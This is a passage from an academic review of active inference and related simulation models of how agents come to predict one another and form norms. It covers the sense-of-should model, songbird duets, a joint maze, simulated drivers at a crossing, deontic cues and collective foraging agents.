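Researchers could therefore test the model against an account based on sanctions. If the pressure to conform comes from avoiding uncertainty, people should feel more of it when they can't tell how others will react than when they know that mild disapproval will follow. In *Our brains use morality to save energy*, Theriault-Brown, one of the model's creators, later denied that threats of punishment or ostracism guide compliance with norms, and attributed compliance to the avoidance of metabolic and emotional discomfort. The 2021 article's weaker position, that several motives operate together, is easier to defend because a reliable punishment can deter people without surprising them.

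A separate difficulty is that "expect" can mean either predict or demand. In the formula, p_B is a prediction, or what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. Suppose Bob predicts that Amelia will drop her litter but thinks that she ought not to. The formula implies that she should drop it, because picking it up would surprise him. Social pressure would surely push her the other way. The article's examples often combine the two meanings, as when a father "expects" his children to share his values, which is both a prediction and a demand. A defender could say that Bob's behaviour will change more if Amelia ignores his demands than if she behaves better than he predicted. That may be true, but then her error no longer depends on the gap between her behaviour and his prediction, and the model needs another term for what Bob wants.

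### Coasting, constructing and the doormat

If an agent always benefited from conforming to others' expectations, it would never do anything new. Conforming also reinforces itself, because it keeps people predictable, which makes their expectations easier to work out and so easier to meet. Theriault and colleagues accept that this could turn an agent into a "doormat" and harm its survival or reproduction, so the agent has to weigh predictability against its needs for food, sex and safety.

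Amelia also has a reason to seek out surprises, because she learns from them. The article distinguishes between coasting, which means relying on one's existing model of the world, and constructing, which means accepting prediction errors now in order to predict better later. Conforming is a way of coasting. It protects the effort Amelia has already put into learning about Bob, because if he changed, she would have to learn about him again. Asking a speaker an awkward question is a way of constructing, because it disrupts the room but may produce an informative answer.

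This distinction lets the model avoid the dark-room problem but makes it harder to test, because it can explain Amelia's behavior whether she conforms, which counts as coasting, or breaks a rule, which may count as constructing. Predicting which she will do requires knowing how people balance the two. Theriault and colleagues say this is beyond the scope of their article and would take a general theory of value and decision-making. They suggest that the balance shifts with age, so children should mind unpredictable company less than adults do, and older adults should try hardest to keep their social lives stable.

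Amelia could also save effort by avoiding Bob instead of conforming to his expectations. The article predicts that people will sometimes avoid strangers and members of other groups, whose expectations are harder to guess and whose company is therefore more tiring. A wish to reduce uncertainty about others can thus split people into groups of similar members as well as bring them together. A predictable social life also need not be friendly, because someone who knows what everyone expects can use that knowledge to plan long alliances or to choose the best moment for a betrayal.

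### Finding out what others expect

Amelia cannot see Bob's predictions, so she has to guess them. Suppose her guess is q and its error is ε, so that what Bob really predicts is q + ε. Then:

e_A ∝ | b_A − (q + ε) |

If she does exactly what she thinks he predicts, b_A equals q and only the size of ε remains. How much Bob then surprises her measures how wrong her guess was. Theriault and colleagues call this interactive inference and compare it to science, with the guess as the hypothesis, Amelia's behaviour as the experiment and Bob's reaction as the evidence.

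In the article's example, Amelia wonders whether her father expects a phone call on his birthday. She can go by what he expected last year or by what people generally expect on their birthdays. Either way, she infers his expectation from ones she already knows about, which can't explain how she first learned what anyone expects. Trial and error could explain it, since a child can start with a very poor guess and improve it by watching how people respond.

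Each trial gives only limited evidence, though. If Amelia calls and her father is unusually short with her, she learns that something was wrong, but not whether he wanted a visit, a later call or no call. He might also have slept badly. She would need several attempts to find out, and each would reduce the predictability she was trying to protect. The process resembles Luhmann's answer to double contingency, which also begins with a tentative move.

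### Stabilising and directing influence

Amelia influences Bob by conforming, even though she seems to be the one giving way. Theriault and colleagues call this stabilising influence, because it keeps Bob doing what he already does. Directing influence makes someone do a particular thing, such as pass the salt. The two work well together. If Bob has a sense of should, Amelia doesn't need to threaten or reward him. She only has to tell him that she would like the salt, and he passes it to keep his own surroundings predictable.

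Amelia can also change Bob's prediction to fit her behaviour. The article's example is borrowing a pen from a colleague's desk. Snatching it would startle the colleague, so one says "I'll use this pen" first. This works even on someone with no sense of "should", since the listener only has to update a prediction. Similarly, Amelia could have messaged Bob to say she would be half an hour late.

An agent that announces its plans can be both unusual and predictable, so wanting to be predictable does not by itself produce conformity. If Amelia wants to meet at half past ten and Bob at ten, settling on either time removes all uncertainty, and the formula gives zero in both cases. Who adapts presumably depends on how much each minds the inconvenience, or on who has more power, and those are matters of payoff.

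### Guilt and games

Economists have studied a similar motive under the name of guilt aversion, the wish to avoid letting others down. Theriault and colleagues discuss a model by Chang and colleagues of a trust game, in which an investor gives money to a trustee, the sum is multiplied, and the trustee can return any amount or keep everything. The trustee in this model wants money but loses satisfaction through guilt:

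guilt = θ × (amount the trustee believes the investor expects − amount returned)

Here θ is how much the trustee cares about disappointing the investor. Theriault and colleagues describe this formula as equivalent to theirs, since both include the difference between what someone does and what they believe another person expects. If so, we cannot tell from behaviour that fits the formula whether people are avoiding guilt or unpredictability.

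The two formulas are not quite equivalent, however. Suppose the trustee believes that the investor expects $10 back, but returns $15. The guilt term is negative because the investor receives more than the expected amount. But the gap between behaviour and prediction is still $5, the same as if the trustee had returned $5, so in the sense-of-should model, exceeding the expectation creates as much pressure as falling short of it by the same amount. Comparing the two cases would help to distinguish the theories, although people may also be reluctant to return extra simply because they want to keep the money.

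Games may not be the best place to look for a sense of should. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the players know the payoff for every combination of moves, and the only unknown is what the other player will choose. Outside the laboratory, people can't be sure whether a favour will be returned or a betrayal will have consequences. Theriault and colleagues argue that conforming is a safe default under those conditions, with a small but immediate benefit. They conclude that such games remove the uncertainty that makes a sense of should useful. The point is fair, but it also means that selfish play in these games is little evidence for or against the theory.

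### A fragile motive

In *The epistemic value of conformity*, one of several published comments on the article, Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021) discuss how a sense of should could create spontaneous order (order that nobody designed). They also describe the sense of should as intrinsically fragile because it is an epistemic motivation, a motivation to know what will happen. They relate it to the broken-windows effect, in which visible signs of disorder are thought to encourage more disorder.

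The model gives a reason to expect conformity to be fragile. Amelia benefits from conforming because it keeps other people doing what they were doing before, so she gains little if they were already erratic. In a canteen where everyone queues, someone who pushes in disrupts an arrangement that lets people predict each other, and she loses by it too. Once half the people are pushing in, her queueing hardly makes the room more predictable, and she gets her lunch later. Each person who stops queueing weakens the reason for the rest to continue. Someone who valued fairness for its own sake, or who faced a fine for pushing in, would still have a reason to queue.

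Theriault and colleagues suggest that people will put up with a bad arrangement while it is stable, and may abandon it quickly once it stops making life predictable. They quote Martin Luther King Jr.'s description of Black life in the American South as "never quite knowing what to expect next". People in that position have less predictability to lose by challenging the arrangement, even though others may find it orderly.

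Another comment, *Mentalising allostasis* (Fotopoulou, 2021), turned to the body and discussed the sense that one should eat. A further comment, *How should the political animals of the 21st century feel?* (Tsakiris, 2021), turned to politics. The model's creators replied to the comments in *Situating and extending the sense of should* (Barrett, Young and Theriault, 2021).

### Two motives in a simulation

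Theriault and colleagues stated the sense-of-should model as a set of proportionalities and did not simulate it. Nearly two decades earlier, Dittrich and colleagues had simulated double contingency with agents that exchange numbered signs and have two motives very similar to those in the model. The first is to show the sign that the other agent expects, which they call expectation-expectation, after Luhmann. The second is to show a sign to which the other agent's reaction will be predictable, which they call expectation-certainty. In the sense-of-should model, Amelia conforms to Bob's expectations for the sake of certainty, but in the simulation the two motives are separate and can conflict.

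Before choosing a sign, an agent consults two memories. One records how it has replied to each sign in the past, and it assumes that the other agent expects more of the same. The other memory records how its partner has reacted to each of its own signs. From this the agent calculates how certain it can be of the next reaction:

certainty = 1 − H / log₂ N

H is the entropy of the reactions it predicts and N is the number of signs, so certainty is 0 when every reaction seems equally likely and 1 when only one seems possible. The agent then gives each sign i a value:

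value of i = (1 − α) × expectation of i + α × certainty after i + a small constant

The weight α balances the motives. At α = 0 the agent cares only about meeting expectations, and at α = 1 only about certainty. The agent picks a sign with probability proportional to the sign's value raised to the power γ, and the constant gives every sign a small chance of being picked. At γ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as γ rises it picks the sign with the highest value more often.

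Suppose there are two signs, the weights are equal and γ = 2. Agent A has no experience, so it picks at random and happens to answer sign 1 with sign 1. B has now seen one reaction to sign 1 and none to sign 2, so it is slightly more certain how A will react to sign 1 and chooses it with a probability of about 51%. If B does choose sign 1, A must answer it again. A answered with sign 1 last time, so it assumes that B expects the same and repeats the sign with a probability of about 59%. Almost all of A's bias toward sign 1 comes from the wish to meet B's expectations, because a single precedent has barely affected certainty.

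In longer runs, pairs of agents became orderly under a wide range of settings. One pair, with 64 signs to choose from and no interest in certainty, settled on four signs each after about 400 steps. At step 1950, B happened to show a sign it hardly ever used. A could not tell what B expected in return and replied almost at random, which confused B as well. The disorder lasted until about step 2200, when the agents settled on a new pattern of five signs each. Theriault and colleagues describe a very similar process, in which one agent's violation changes the other's behaviour, and that change then affects the first agent. But the same pair withstood smaller disturbances later in the run, so the effect of a violation depended heavily on the circumstances.

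When chance played a fairly large part in the agents' choices, agents that tried only to meet expectations or only to make the future predictable were quite certain about what to do, but agents that gave the two motives equal weight were much less certain. At some of these settings, trying only to meet expectations led to a more predictable future than trying directly to make the future predictable.

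### From two agents to many

Most norms involve more than two people, so Dittrich and colleagues extended the simulation to larger groups. At each step, a randomly chosen agent reacts to the sign of another randomly chosen agent. The agents cannot recognise individuals.

The researchers measured order in a group by imagining an outside player who can inspect every agent's memory. The player then sees a sign and must guess how a randomly chosen agent will react to it, without knowing which agent it is. Order is 0 if the player can do no better than chance and 1 if the player can always be right. Order is different from the agents' own certainty. In one run with 20 agents that cared only about certainty, every agent was completely sure what to do, because each always showed the same sign whatever it saw. But the agents had settled on 15 different signs between them, and order was only 0.39.

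When agents used their own past replies to judge what others expected, order declined as the group grew. The method works for a pair because the partner has seen those replies. In a large group, an agent's next partner has probably never seen them and has no reason to expect similar replies.

The researchers then had each agent judge expectations by how others had reacted to its own signs. Agents with no interest in certainty now developed shared habits. In one group of ten, everyone used the same three signs and reacted to them in the same way. Order was nearly perfect in groups of fewer than ten, but it still fell in larger ones, because an agent knew nothing about how others would react to signs it had never shown.

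In the last version, three randomly chosen observers watched each exchange and remembered the reaction. Order reached its maximum and stayed there regardless of the number of agents, but only if the agents cared solely about meeting expectations. When they gave equal weight to certainty, or cared only about certainty, order broke down as the number of agents grew. This is probably because agents seeking certainty prefer signs they already have experience with, and since their experiences differ, they can each settle into a private habit.

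Dittrich and colleagues warn against generalizing this result before they can explain it theoretically and have tried other kinds of memory. The damage from mixing the motives disappeared with at least one other type of memory. Random meetings are also unrealistic, since people deal mostly with those they know. Two later studies changed who interacts with whom. Kron, Schimank and Lasarczyk (2003), in *Double Contingency and the Relevance of Networks for Communication Systems*, studied how order forms under different arrangements of agents and how disturbances affect it. Lasarczyk and Kron (2005), in *Coordination in Scaling Actor Constellations*, argued for the advantages of small-world networks, in which most links are local but a few long ones connect distant parts of the group.

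The results fit poorly with the idea that people conform in order to be certain, but they do not refute it. Amelia conforms because she wants certainty, whereas these agents weigh certainty against conforming and sometimes give up one for the other. The simulation also assumes that agents want to meet expectations, while Theriault and colleagues set out to explain where that wish comes from.

In the version that worked for large groups, an agent meets expectations by looking up what others usually do in response to a sign and tending to do the same. Dittrich and colleagues compare this to learned imitation. The agent has no separate record of what any particular partner expects of it, but it does well without one because by then a record of what others do is also a good guide to what they expect.

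## How two agents that share a model come to predict each other

In the version of Dittrich and colleagues' simulation that worked for large groups, an agent used its record of what others usually do both to predict their reactions and to choose its own reactions. A model used in both ways is agent-neutral, meaning it describes "what is done here" and applies equally to oneself and others. Friston and Frith argue that such a model removes the regress of double contingency, provided the two brains are alike and each treats its own behaviour and the other's as coming from the same source.

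Two people singing a hymn they both know only have to work out where they are in it to predict the next note, whoever sings it. Neither needs a theory of what the other thinks about them. Friston and Frith conclude that, strictly speaking, each brain predicts what it would do itself at that point, not what the other will do. The prediction comes true because the other is following the same hymn.

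### Two birds and one song

Friston and Frith tested the idea on a pair of simulated songbirds. Each bird's generative model has two levels. A fast process sets the pitch and volume of the chirps, and a process about ten times slower changes how the fast one behaves, which groups the chirps into songs. Both processes are Lorenz systems, a standard example of chaos. Two copies of such a system that start from slightly different values soon behave quite differently, so sharing a model is not enough to keep the birds synchronized.

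A listening bird uses the model to predict the next sound, and corrects its estimate of both levels when the prediction is wrong. When the researchers cut off the last chirps of a song, the bird's prediction error rose sharply, although there was nothing to hear. The bird also briefly perceived a chirp at about the right moment, but at too low a pitch.

To sing, the bird uses the same model to predict the movements of its vocal organ, and its reflexes produce those movements. But it hears its own voice slightly late. If it gives this sound full weight, it treats the delay as an error and keeps revising its place in the song. In the simulation, the bird then produced a faint, high-pitched noise with none of the song's structure. Sensory attenuation solves this problem by lowering the precision of what the bird hears while it sings. When Friston and Frith reduced this precision by a factor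 of e², or about 7.4, the song returned.

A bird that reduces the precision of its hearing to sing can't learn much from another bird at the same time, so the two have to take turns. Each listened for two seconds while the other sang, and then they swapped. The song model doesn't specify whose turn it is or assign the song to either bird. A bird's role depends only on how much precision it gives to its hearing and to its own movements.

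The birds began at random points in the song. When they were too far apart to hear each other, their internal states diverged. Within earshot, the listener's estimates matched the singer's by the end of the first two seconds, and the listener took up the song where the singer had left off. Each stretch of song differed from the one before, so the birds were not just repeating what they heard.

### Generalised synchrony

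Friston and Frith describe this result as a case of generalised synchrony. Two systems are in generalised synchrony when the state of one determines the state of the other:

y = φ(x)

Here x is the state of the first system, y is the state of the second and φ is a fixed rule connecting them. The states can look different, as long as someone who knew x and φ could work out y. In the special case of identical synchrony, y = x. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens observed synchrony in pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Tiny movements of the beam brought the clocks into step. The birds reached identical synchrony because their models were identical.

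Friston and Frith make the stronger claim that synchrony is inevitable when two systems try to predict each other. An agent that minimises free energy keeps its average surprise low, and so stays within a small set of states. If its surroundings are just another such agent, the state of each limits the states the other can be in. The argument moves from the entropy of an agent's observations to the volume of the set of states the pair can occupy, which Friston and Frith acknowledge are formally distinct. Agents that learn about each other can still fail to synchronise.

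The simulation itself supports a narrower conclusion, that two agents who already know a song can find their place in it together. Friston and Frith say that it worked only because they gave both birds the same model. They also fixed when each bird sang and listened, whereas real speakers have to work out when to talk. The duet is closer to Parsons's solution to double contingency than to Luhmann's, and it is open to the same objection as Parsons's, that the shared model itself needs explaining.

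### Learning each other's song

*Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* (Friston and Frith, 2015) offers part of the explanation by simulating two songbirds. Each bird's song comes from a slow process that influences a fast one, and a number, θ, sets how strong that influence is. A high θ produces a rich song, and as θ falls to zero the song becomes simpler and disappears. The first bird started with a θ of 0.5 and the second with 1. After each exchange, both birds updated their estimates of θ from what they had heard. Over 32 one-second exchanges, the two values moved towards each other, the birds synchronised, and both ended up with fairly rich songs.

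The second bird seems to be the teacher here, but it also had to hear the first bird to keep singing. When the birds could not hear each other, both forgot how to sing, and their songs disappeared by about the sixteenth exchange. Birds in this model learn mainly while listening. A bird that hears only silence lowers its θ, because a model that produces no song explains silence best.

Each isolated bird in effect learned to fall silent, like an agent that stays in a dark room because little happens there to surprise it. Being together kept the pair singing. But two silent birds would also predict each other perfectly, so minimising prediction error does not by itself explain why the pair continued to sing. They presumably did so because both started with songs lively enough to give the other something to learn.

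The birds also had little to learn, because they differed in only one number and shared everything else, including the slow process that organises the song. Friston and Frith report that they tried several versions before finding one that the birds could learn efficiently, and say that the simulations only illustrate what can happen.

Two agents need not change their models equally to predict each other. When one person explains a new idea to another, the listener has vague expectations and gives a lot of weight to prediction errors, so the listener's model changes more. Friston and Frith joke that after their own conversations about free energy, Frith's concept of it had changed a lot and Friston's a little. On this account, the less confident agent adapts more, whether or not the other is right.

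An agent-neutral model also fits poorly when people want different things. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes a design for strategic games in which each agent keeps separate models of itself and its opponent. Before acting, the agent uses its model of the opponent to estimate the opponent's expected free energy, and it counts the opponent's welfare in its own decision. This design might be useful to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though two birds that share a song don't need it.

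### Signalling a shared goal

The birds become predictable to each other without trying, but *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates agents that take a longer route to show a partner their goal. Two agents start at opposite ends of a "joint maze" with 21 locations and have to press the same button, either red or blue. The buttons are on either side of the centre. An agent can reach one in three moves along the central corridor, but the first two moves are the same for both buttons, so its partner can't tell which one it has chosen until the last move. The route around the edge takes five moves, but the first move already shows which button the agent is heading for.

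Each agent has a belief about the pair's joint goal, with four possibilities: both press red, both press blue, or one presses each in either order. At every step, the agent observes both positions, updates this belief, plans for both of them and makes its own move. It assumes that its partner acts efficiently, so a partner closer to blue is probably going to blue. Before an adjustment for how certain the observer already is, the model calculates:

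support for blue = distance from red / (distance from red + distance from blue)

For example, a partner three units from red and one unit from blue gives blue a score of 0.75.

In the first simulation, neither agent knew whether they should both press red or both press blue, and each thought the two goals equally likely. Their beliefs were identical, but they often failed at first because both were uncertain. Their beliefs then moved apart as they considered different goals, and came together again when one happened to follow the other. After that, the pair succeeded almost every time. If the researchers reversed one agent's belief, the pair usually recovered within a few trials.

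The agents also found out after each trial whether they had succeeded, so they might have learned to coordinate by trial and error. To check this, Maisto and colleagues removed the agents' ability to infer goals from positions but kept the feedback. Performance fell drastically, and the agents kept switching between the buttons. Maisto and colleagues acknowledge that giving the feedback more weight might have improved these results.

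In the second simulation, the leader knew that the right button was red, but the follower did not. The leader tended to take the long route in the early trials and switched to the short one as the follower became more certain. By about the tenth trial, the short route was the leader's most likely choice. People playing the leader in an earlier experiment with a similar maze did much the same, and usually took the short route only when they thought the follower was almost certain.

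Earlier models added a special term to encourage this kind of signalling. Here it follows from the ordinary formula for expected free energy, because the leader is uncertain about what the follower will do. The leader is sure that it will press red itself, but initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to both pressing red and 0.5 to the follower pressing blue. Its belief about the joint goal therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, even though it knows the right answer. Expected free energy favours plans that reduce this uncertainty, and the long route does so by making the goal easy to infer. When Maisto and colleagues removed the part of the formula that values information, the leader signalled significantly less and the pair's success rate rose more slowly.

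The leader thus needs no extra reward for helping the follower, but it does prefer joint success, since it gets a good outcome only if both agents press red. The model has no separate variable for what the follower believes. It uses uncertainty about the pair's goal to represent the follower's uncertainty, which works because the two agents want the same thing. The model would not work for a leader who gained from sending the follower to the wrong button, and Maisto and colleagues leave competitive tasks to future research.

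### The expectation that other minds are alike

The birds and the maze agents both begin with much in common. Some active inference theorists suggest that people do too, because evolution has given them a prior belief that other people's minds are like their own. On this view, people communicate to find evidence that the belief is true. When an infant points at a dog and the adult looks at it and smiles, the infant gets evidence that they are both attending to the dog and feel the same way about it. Infants start to point at about 9 to 12 months, and they are dissatisfied when adults ignore them or respond without sharing their interest.

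The theory also explains why people who have a lot in common need few words to understand each other. You can mention Santa Claus by name to someone who grew up with him, but you may have to describe an old man in a red suit who brings presents to children to someone who didn't. Successful communication also makes people more alike, so the belief that they are alike tends to be self-fulfilling. Shared words and customs then give the next generation a better reason to believe this.

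However, this prior belief is also a preference, since it leads people to seek signs of agreement and feel disappointed without them. It comes from evolution, like an animal's fixed expectation of being fed. It does not follow from minimising uncertainty, since an infant that wanted only to predict adults could learn from one who reliably ignored it.

### Two drivers at a crossing

A driver approaching a crossing has a more practical need to know what another person will do. Schumann, Engström and colleagues simulate two cars on crossing paths in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (2026). Several of them work for Waymo, which develops self-driving cars. They built on *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), in which a single simulated driver reacts to another vehicle. The value of information had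 no significant effect on that driver's choices, because the driver could do little to find out where the other vehicle would go.

With two active drivers, each can respond to the other. At each step a driver updates its beliefs about both cars, imagines where the other might go and scores its own possible plans by expected free energy. It makes a completely new plan only after enough surprising evidence has built up against the current one, which gives it a realistic reaction time. The drivers can reduce their uncertainty about each other in three ways:

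- **Behavioural coupling.** One driver brakes, the other sees this and keeps going, and the first then has more reason to brake.
- **Traffic norms.** A driver gives a low probability to moves by the other that would break a rule, and has a preference against breaking rules itself. The rules in question are to stop at the stop sign and to let whoever is closer to the crossing go first.
- **Explicit signals.** A driver can ask what the other intends to do, or signal that it will give way.

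Asking takes a little effort, so a driver asks only when it expects to learn enough from the answer. It learns most from a clear answer when it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other driver intends to give way, and less as it becomes surer either way. Answering comes instead from a built-in preference for cooperating, which penalizes a driver that plans to give way if it stays silent when it believes the other is asking.

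Both cars started at 10 metres per second. One was 65 metres from the crossing and the other between 65 and 90 metres away, and the researchers ran each starting position 50 times. When one car had a lead of at least 5 metres, or half a second, coupling alone was enough for the leading car to go first every time. With smaller leads, the cars often reached a deadlock, in which both stopped and neither moved again.

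| What the drivers could use | Deadlocks when the cars started level | At other starting distances |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling only | Nearly half of runs | None with a lead of 5 metres or more |
| Coupling and norms | 20% | Some, even with large leads |
| Coupling and signals | None | None |
| All three | None | A few |

Without norms or signals, the drivers' deadlock is a pure case of double contingency. Both drivers brake at about the same rate and stop, and each stays put because the other might start at any moment. They have identical models and both want to cross, but neither can tell which of them will go first. A shared model therefore doesn't guarantee coordination when it allows two equally good outcomes. Small random differences in braking often decided who went first, as Luhmann expected a tentative first move to do.

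Norms reduced deadlocks between evenly matched cars but also caused new ones. Sometimes each driver thought the other had arrived first, so both followed the priority rule and waited. In other runs, the car behind braked late and hard at the stop sign, ended up in front and went first. Signals usually resolved these misunderstandings.

Signals also made the drivers easy to deceive. In a further test, the researchers programmed one car to signal that it would give way and then drive on at a constant speed. The other driver usually avoided a collision if its lead was large enough to get across or small enough to make it suspicious early. With a lead of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 metres, it often became more certain, falsely, that the first car would give way, and trusted the signal until it was too late to stop.

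Schumann and colleagues point out that real road users seldom signal explicitly, and suggest that this is because movement and rules usually settle who goes first. But they did not compare the model with human data, and they describe the reduction of uncertainty as essentially built in. For example, a simulated driver's explicit belief about whether the other driver intends to give way changes only in response to signals, so the driver may ask a car far behind whether it will give way, although the answer is obvious.

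The norms are also built into the simulation. In Bicchieri's terms, each driver has empirical expectations about the other and a preference for obeying the rules, but no beliefs about what the other driver thinks it ought to do. The simulation shows how a norm can help two agents coordinate once they have it, but not how they might acquire it.

Schumann and colleagues also interpret agent-neutral models differently from Friston and Frith. In Friston and Frith's account, each bird has an internal model of the shared song. Schumann and colleagues instead give each driver its own model of the crossing, which distinguishes its car from the other driver's. For them, an agent-neutral model arises when the two drivers interact and the futures they expect agree. On this view, the drivers can share an expectation that the red car will go first without either having a general model of "what is done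 here".

### The enactivist objection

Enactivists hold that thinking grows out of bodily action in the world, and many reject the idea that we understand other people by inferring what is in their minds. Hipólito and van Es (2022), in *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference*, direct this objection at "thinking through other minds", a theory that uses active inference to explain how people learn a culture. According to the theory, people have to infer each other's expectations because those expectations are hidden. Hipólito and van Es reply that this treats people as observers of interactions they help create. In real-time interaction, they write, "there is little to infer". An infant reaching for a hug takes part in a meaningful exchange long before it can form theories about its mother's beliefs.

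Hipólito and van Es still accept active inference as a tool scientists use to describe behaviour. In their view, a system can fit the description without containing the model. In Huygens's clocks, for example, each clock's motion carries information about the other's, but neither clock contains a model of the other. Hipólito and van Es accept generalised synchrony as an account of social understanding if it is likewise taken to describe a pattern in what two people do together.

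A defender of active inference can accept much of this. Each of Friston and Frith's birds estimates only its place in a song that both help produce, so neither infers the other's mental states in the sense that enactivists dislike. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) goes further by treating the pair as the unit of study. On that account, social understanding emerges during an interaction as people repeatedly form expectations, violate them and adjust. "Inference" here means a change in a system's internal states that improves its fit to what it senses, which need not involve language or deliberate thought.

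This reply works better for the birds than for the maze agents and drivers, whose models contain explicit beliefs about what the pair or the other driver will do. The maze agents did much worse when they could not infer goals from movements, but this shows only that agents of that design need such inferences. The human leaders are harder for enactivists to explain, because they chose a longer route depending on how uncertain they thought the follower was, and uncertainty can't be seen directly. An enactivist could answer that leaders respond to visible hesitation. Researchers could test this by telling leaders privately that the follower already knows the goal, while the follower continues to hesitate. Leaders who respond only to hesitation should keep taking the long route, and leaders who track the follower's knowledge should switch to the short one.

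## From pairs to populations: models of shared symbols, beliefs and norms

Two simulated drivers can work out who goes first by watching each other, but a real driver meets thousands of strangers and can't model each one separately. A theory that derives norms from mutual prediction therefore has to explain how people predict strangers, and how an arrangement between two people comes to hold among many. Several models published since 2019 address parts of this problem. In each, the researchers build in some of the agreement from the start, such as a common goal or object of attention, and it takes some care to separate this from the agreement the agents reach themselves.

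### Cues that stand in for other people

People may be able to infer each other's expectations from their surroundings. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, give the example of a pedestrian at a red light at 4 a.m. with nobody else around. She could imagine what other people would expect of her, but looking at the light is much quicker. They call the light a deontic cue, meaning one that signals an obligation, and say that waiting has deontic value when the light is red.

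Deontic value is an addition to the score that expected free energy gives a plan. If u is a plan and o is the cue, then, leaving out a constant:

ln P(u | o) = ln P(o | u) + ln P(u)

P(u) is the probability the agent would give the plan from expected free energy alone. P(o | u), the deontic part, is the link the agent has learned between the plan and the cue.

Suppose the pedestrian is at a red light and wants to get home, so based on expected free energy alone she would cross with probability 0.8 and wait with probability 0.2. In her experience, the light is red 90% of the time when people wait and 10% of the time when they cross. Waiting scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and crossing scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so she waits with a probability of about 69%. The learned link contains no information about fines, accidents or anyone's opinion of her. Her other reasons still affect her choice. If she were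 running away from someone and would otherwise cross with probability 0.99, the same red light would make her wait only about 8% of the time.

Constant and colleagues suggest that cues like this build up through repeated action, a process they represent with counts. Suppose walkers are wearing a path at a fork. If eight of the first ten go left and the eleventh goes right, the share going left drops from 80% to 73%. After a thousand walkers in the same proportions, one more going right barely changes that share. Newcomers can therefore rely on a well-used cue, and by following it they strengthen it further. A cue that people could change at will would have little influence. Constant and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that pedestrians could turn green whenever they liked.

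The worn path fits the model better than the traffic light does, because a city installs the light and a timer controls it. Pedestrians' behaviour maintains only the link between red lights and waiting. Once that link exists, a pedestrian no longer needs to model what others think she thinks, because the cue and her own experience are enough.

The same four researchers and Kirmayer developed the theory of "thinking through other minds" (Veissière and colleagues, 2020), which Hipólito and van Es criticise. *Small steps for mankind* (Kastel, Hesp and colleagues, 2023) summarises the theory. According to the theory, people learn a culture mostly without instruction, by taking part in practices that direct their attention and by inferring what other people expect. It also holds that people rely mainly on information about others' expectations to predict and organise behaviour. The two accounts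 fit together because this one describes how people acquire shared expectations and the other explains how people can later act on them without repeating the inference.

It is less clear that deontic value has anything to do with obligation. If everyone walks around a large puddle, the puddle becomes a reliable cue for walking around it, and the formula gives the detour deontic value just as it does waiting at a red light. But nobody thinks a person who walks through the puddle has done wrong. In Bicchieri's terms, the counts record empirical expectations, and the model doesn't represent normative ones separately. Constant and colleagues say that people pay special attention to cues from those with prestige or authority, which might help distinguish the red light from the puddle, but the formula doesn't include this.

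The evidence they discuss is also indirect. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people sometimes went along with a group that had plainly misjudged the length of a line. Deutsch and Gerard varied the set-up and found that the wish for approval did not fully explain this, because participants also treated the others' judgments as evidence. This supports the view that people use one another as sources of information, but it doesn't show that they feel obliged to follow cues. Constant and colleagues say that their model "remains purely theoretical" and needs both simulations and experiments.

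A later simulation by some of the same researchers models norms in a single agent. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) describes a self-driving car that must decide whether to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass. The car's prior preferences depend on the legal context, so it prefers to stay in its lane under one rule and move over under another. The researchers chose this design because laws do not seem to change people's tastes immediately; a teenager doesn't begin to prefer alcohol to chocolate on hearing that the drinking age has dropped. The car can resolve a conflict between two rules, but its designers gave it both rules, and it doesn't learn them from other drivers.

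### Reading a partner and sharing a goal

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, compare two abilities that might help agents who have to work out what others are doing. Two agents look for food on a ring of 60 cells, and neither knows where it is. Each has a chemical sensor that is more likely to fire in some places than in others, so it can gradually locate itself by moving around. One agent's sensor is very good and the other's is very poor. Each agent can also see how far away its partner is and which way its partner last moved. Each has two targets, one shared and one its own.

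The first ability is theory of mind, here meaning the ability to infer a partner's position from its goals. The weak agent knows the strong agent's targets and assumes that an agent at a target will tend to stay there. If the strong agent stops, the weak agent can guess where it has stopped and then use the distance between them to work out its own position. Only the weak agent has this ability, because its wandering would mislead a partner that tried to learn from it.

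The second ability is goal alignment, in which an agent plays down the target it doesn't share:

desire = shared goal + (1 − γ) × private goal

At γ = 0 an agent pursues both goals, and at γ = 1 it drops the private one. The researchers ran each combination 180 times, from starting points spread around the ring.

| | Theory of mind | Goal alignment | Weak agent | Group performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
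| Model 1 | No | No | Slow and inaccurate | Low |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | Faster than in Model 1 | No apparent improvement |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | Slower than in Model 2 | Better |
| Model 4 | Yes | Yes | Clearly improved | Best |

Theory of mind alone helped the weak agent but not the group, because the two agents went to their shared and private targets about equally often. It also left the weak agent unsure of its position, since a partner that has stopped could be at either of two targets. This is 1 bit of uncertainty if the targets are equally likely, and it disappears if there is only one possible target. In a typical run of Model 4, the strong agent located itself after about 25 to 50 steps. The weak agent's belief became sharp at around step 150, when it could interpret its partner's behavior.

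More theory of mind is not always better. An agent that gives its partner's movements too much weight may become certain too early and follow a confident partner to the wrong place. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to research on basketball, in which novice teams focused more on their own teammates than expert teams did, and the experts could attend more to the game.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe the alignment between individual and group as emerging from the agents themselves, without outside incentives. However, they also say that they assigned the shared goals from outside, and they set γ to 1 in Models 3 and 4. They measure group performance by how close agents get to the food source the group is supposed to find, so removing the other targets unsurprisingly improved it. The "group" is a set of copies of the same pair, each in a separate world, and no belief or custom can pass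 from one pair to another. They list shared norms as the next step after shared goals, but they did not simulate them.

In the simulation, the weak agent uses its partner's behaviour as a source of information, which the single-agent view can easily explain. Goal alignment then makes the partner more informative by making its behaviour less ambiguous. The mutual account predicts this effect from a wish to be predictable, but no agent in the simulation has such a wish or chooses to give up its private goal.

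### Choosing whom to talk to

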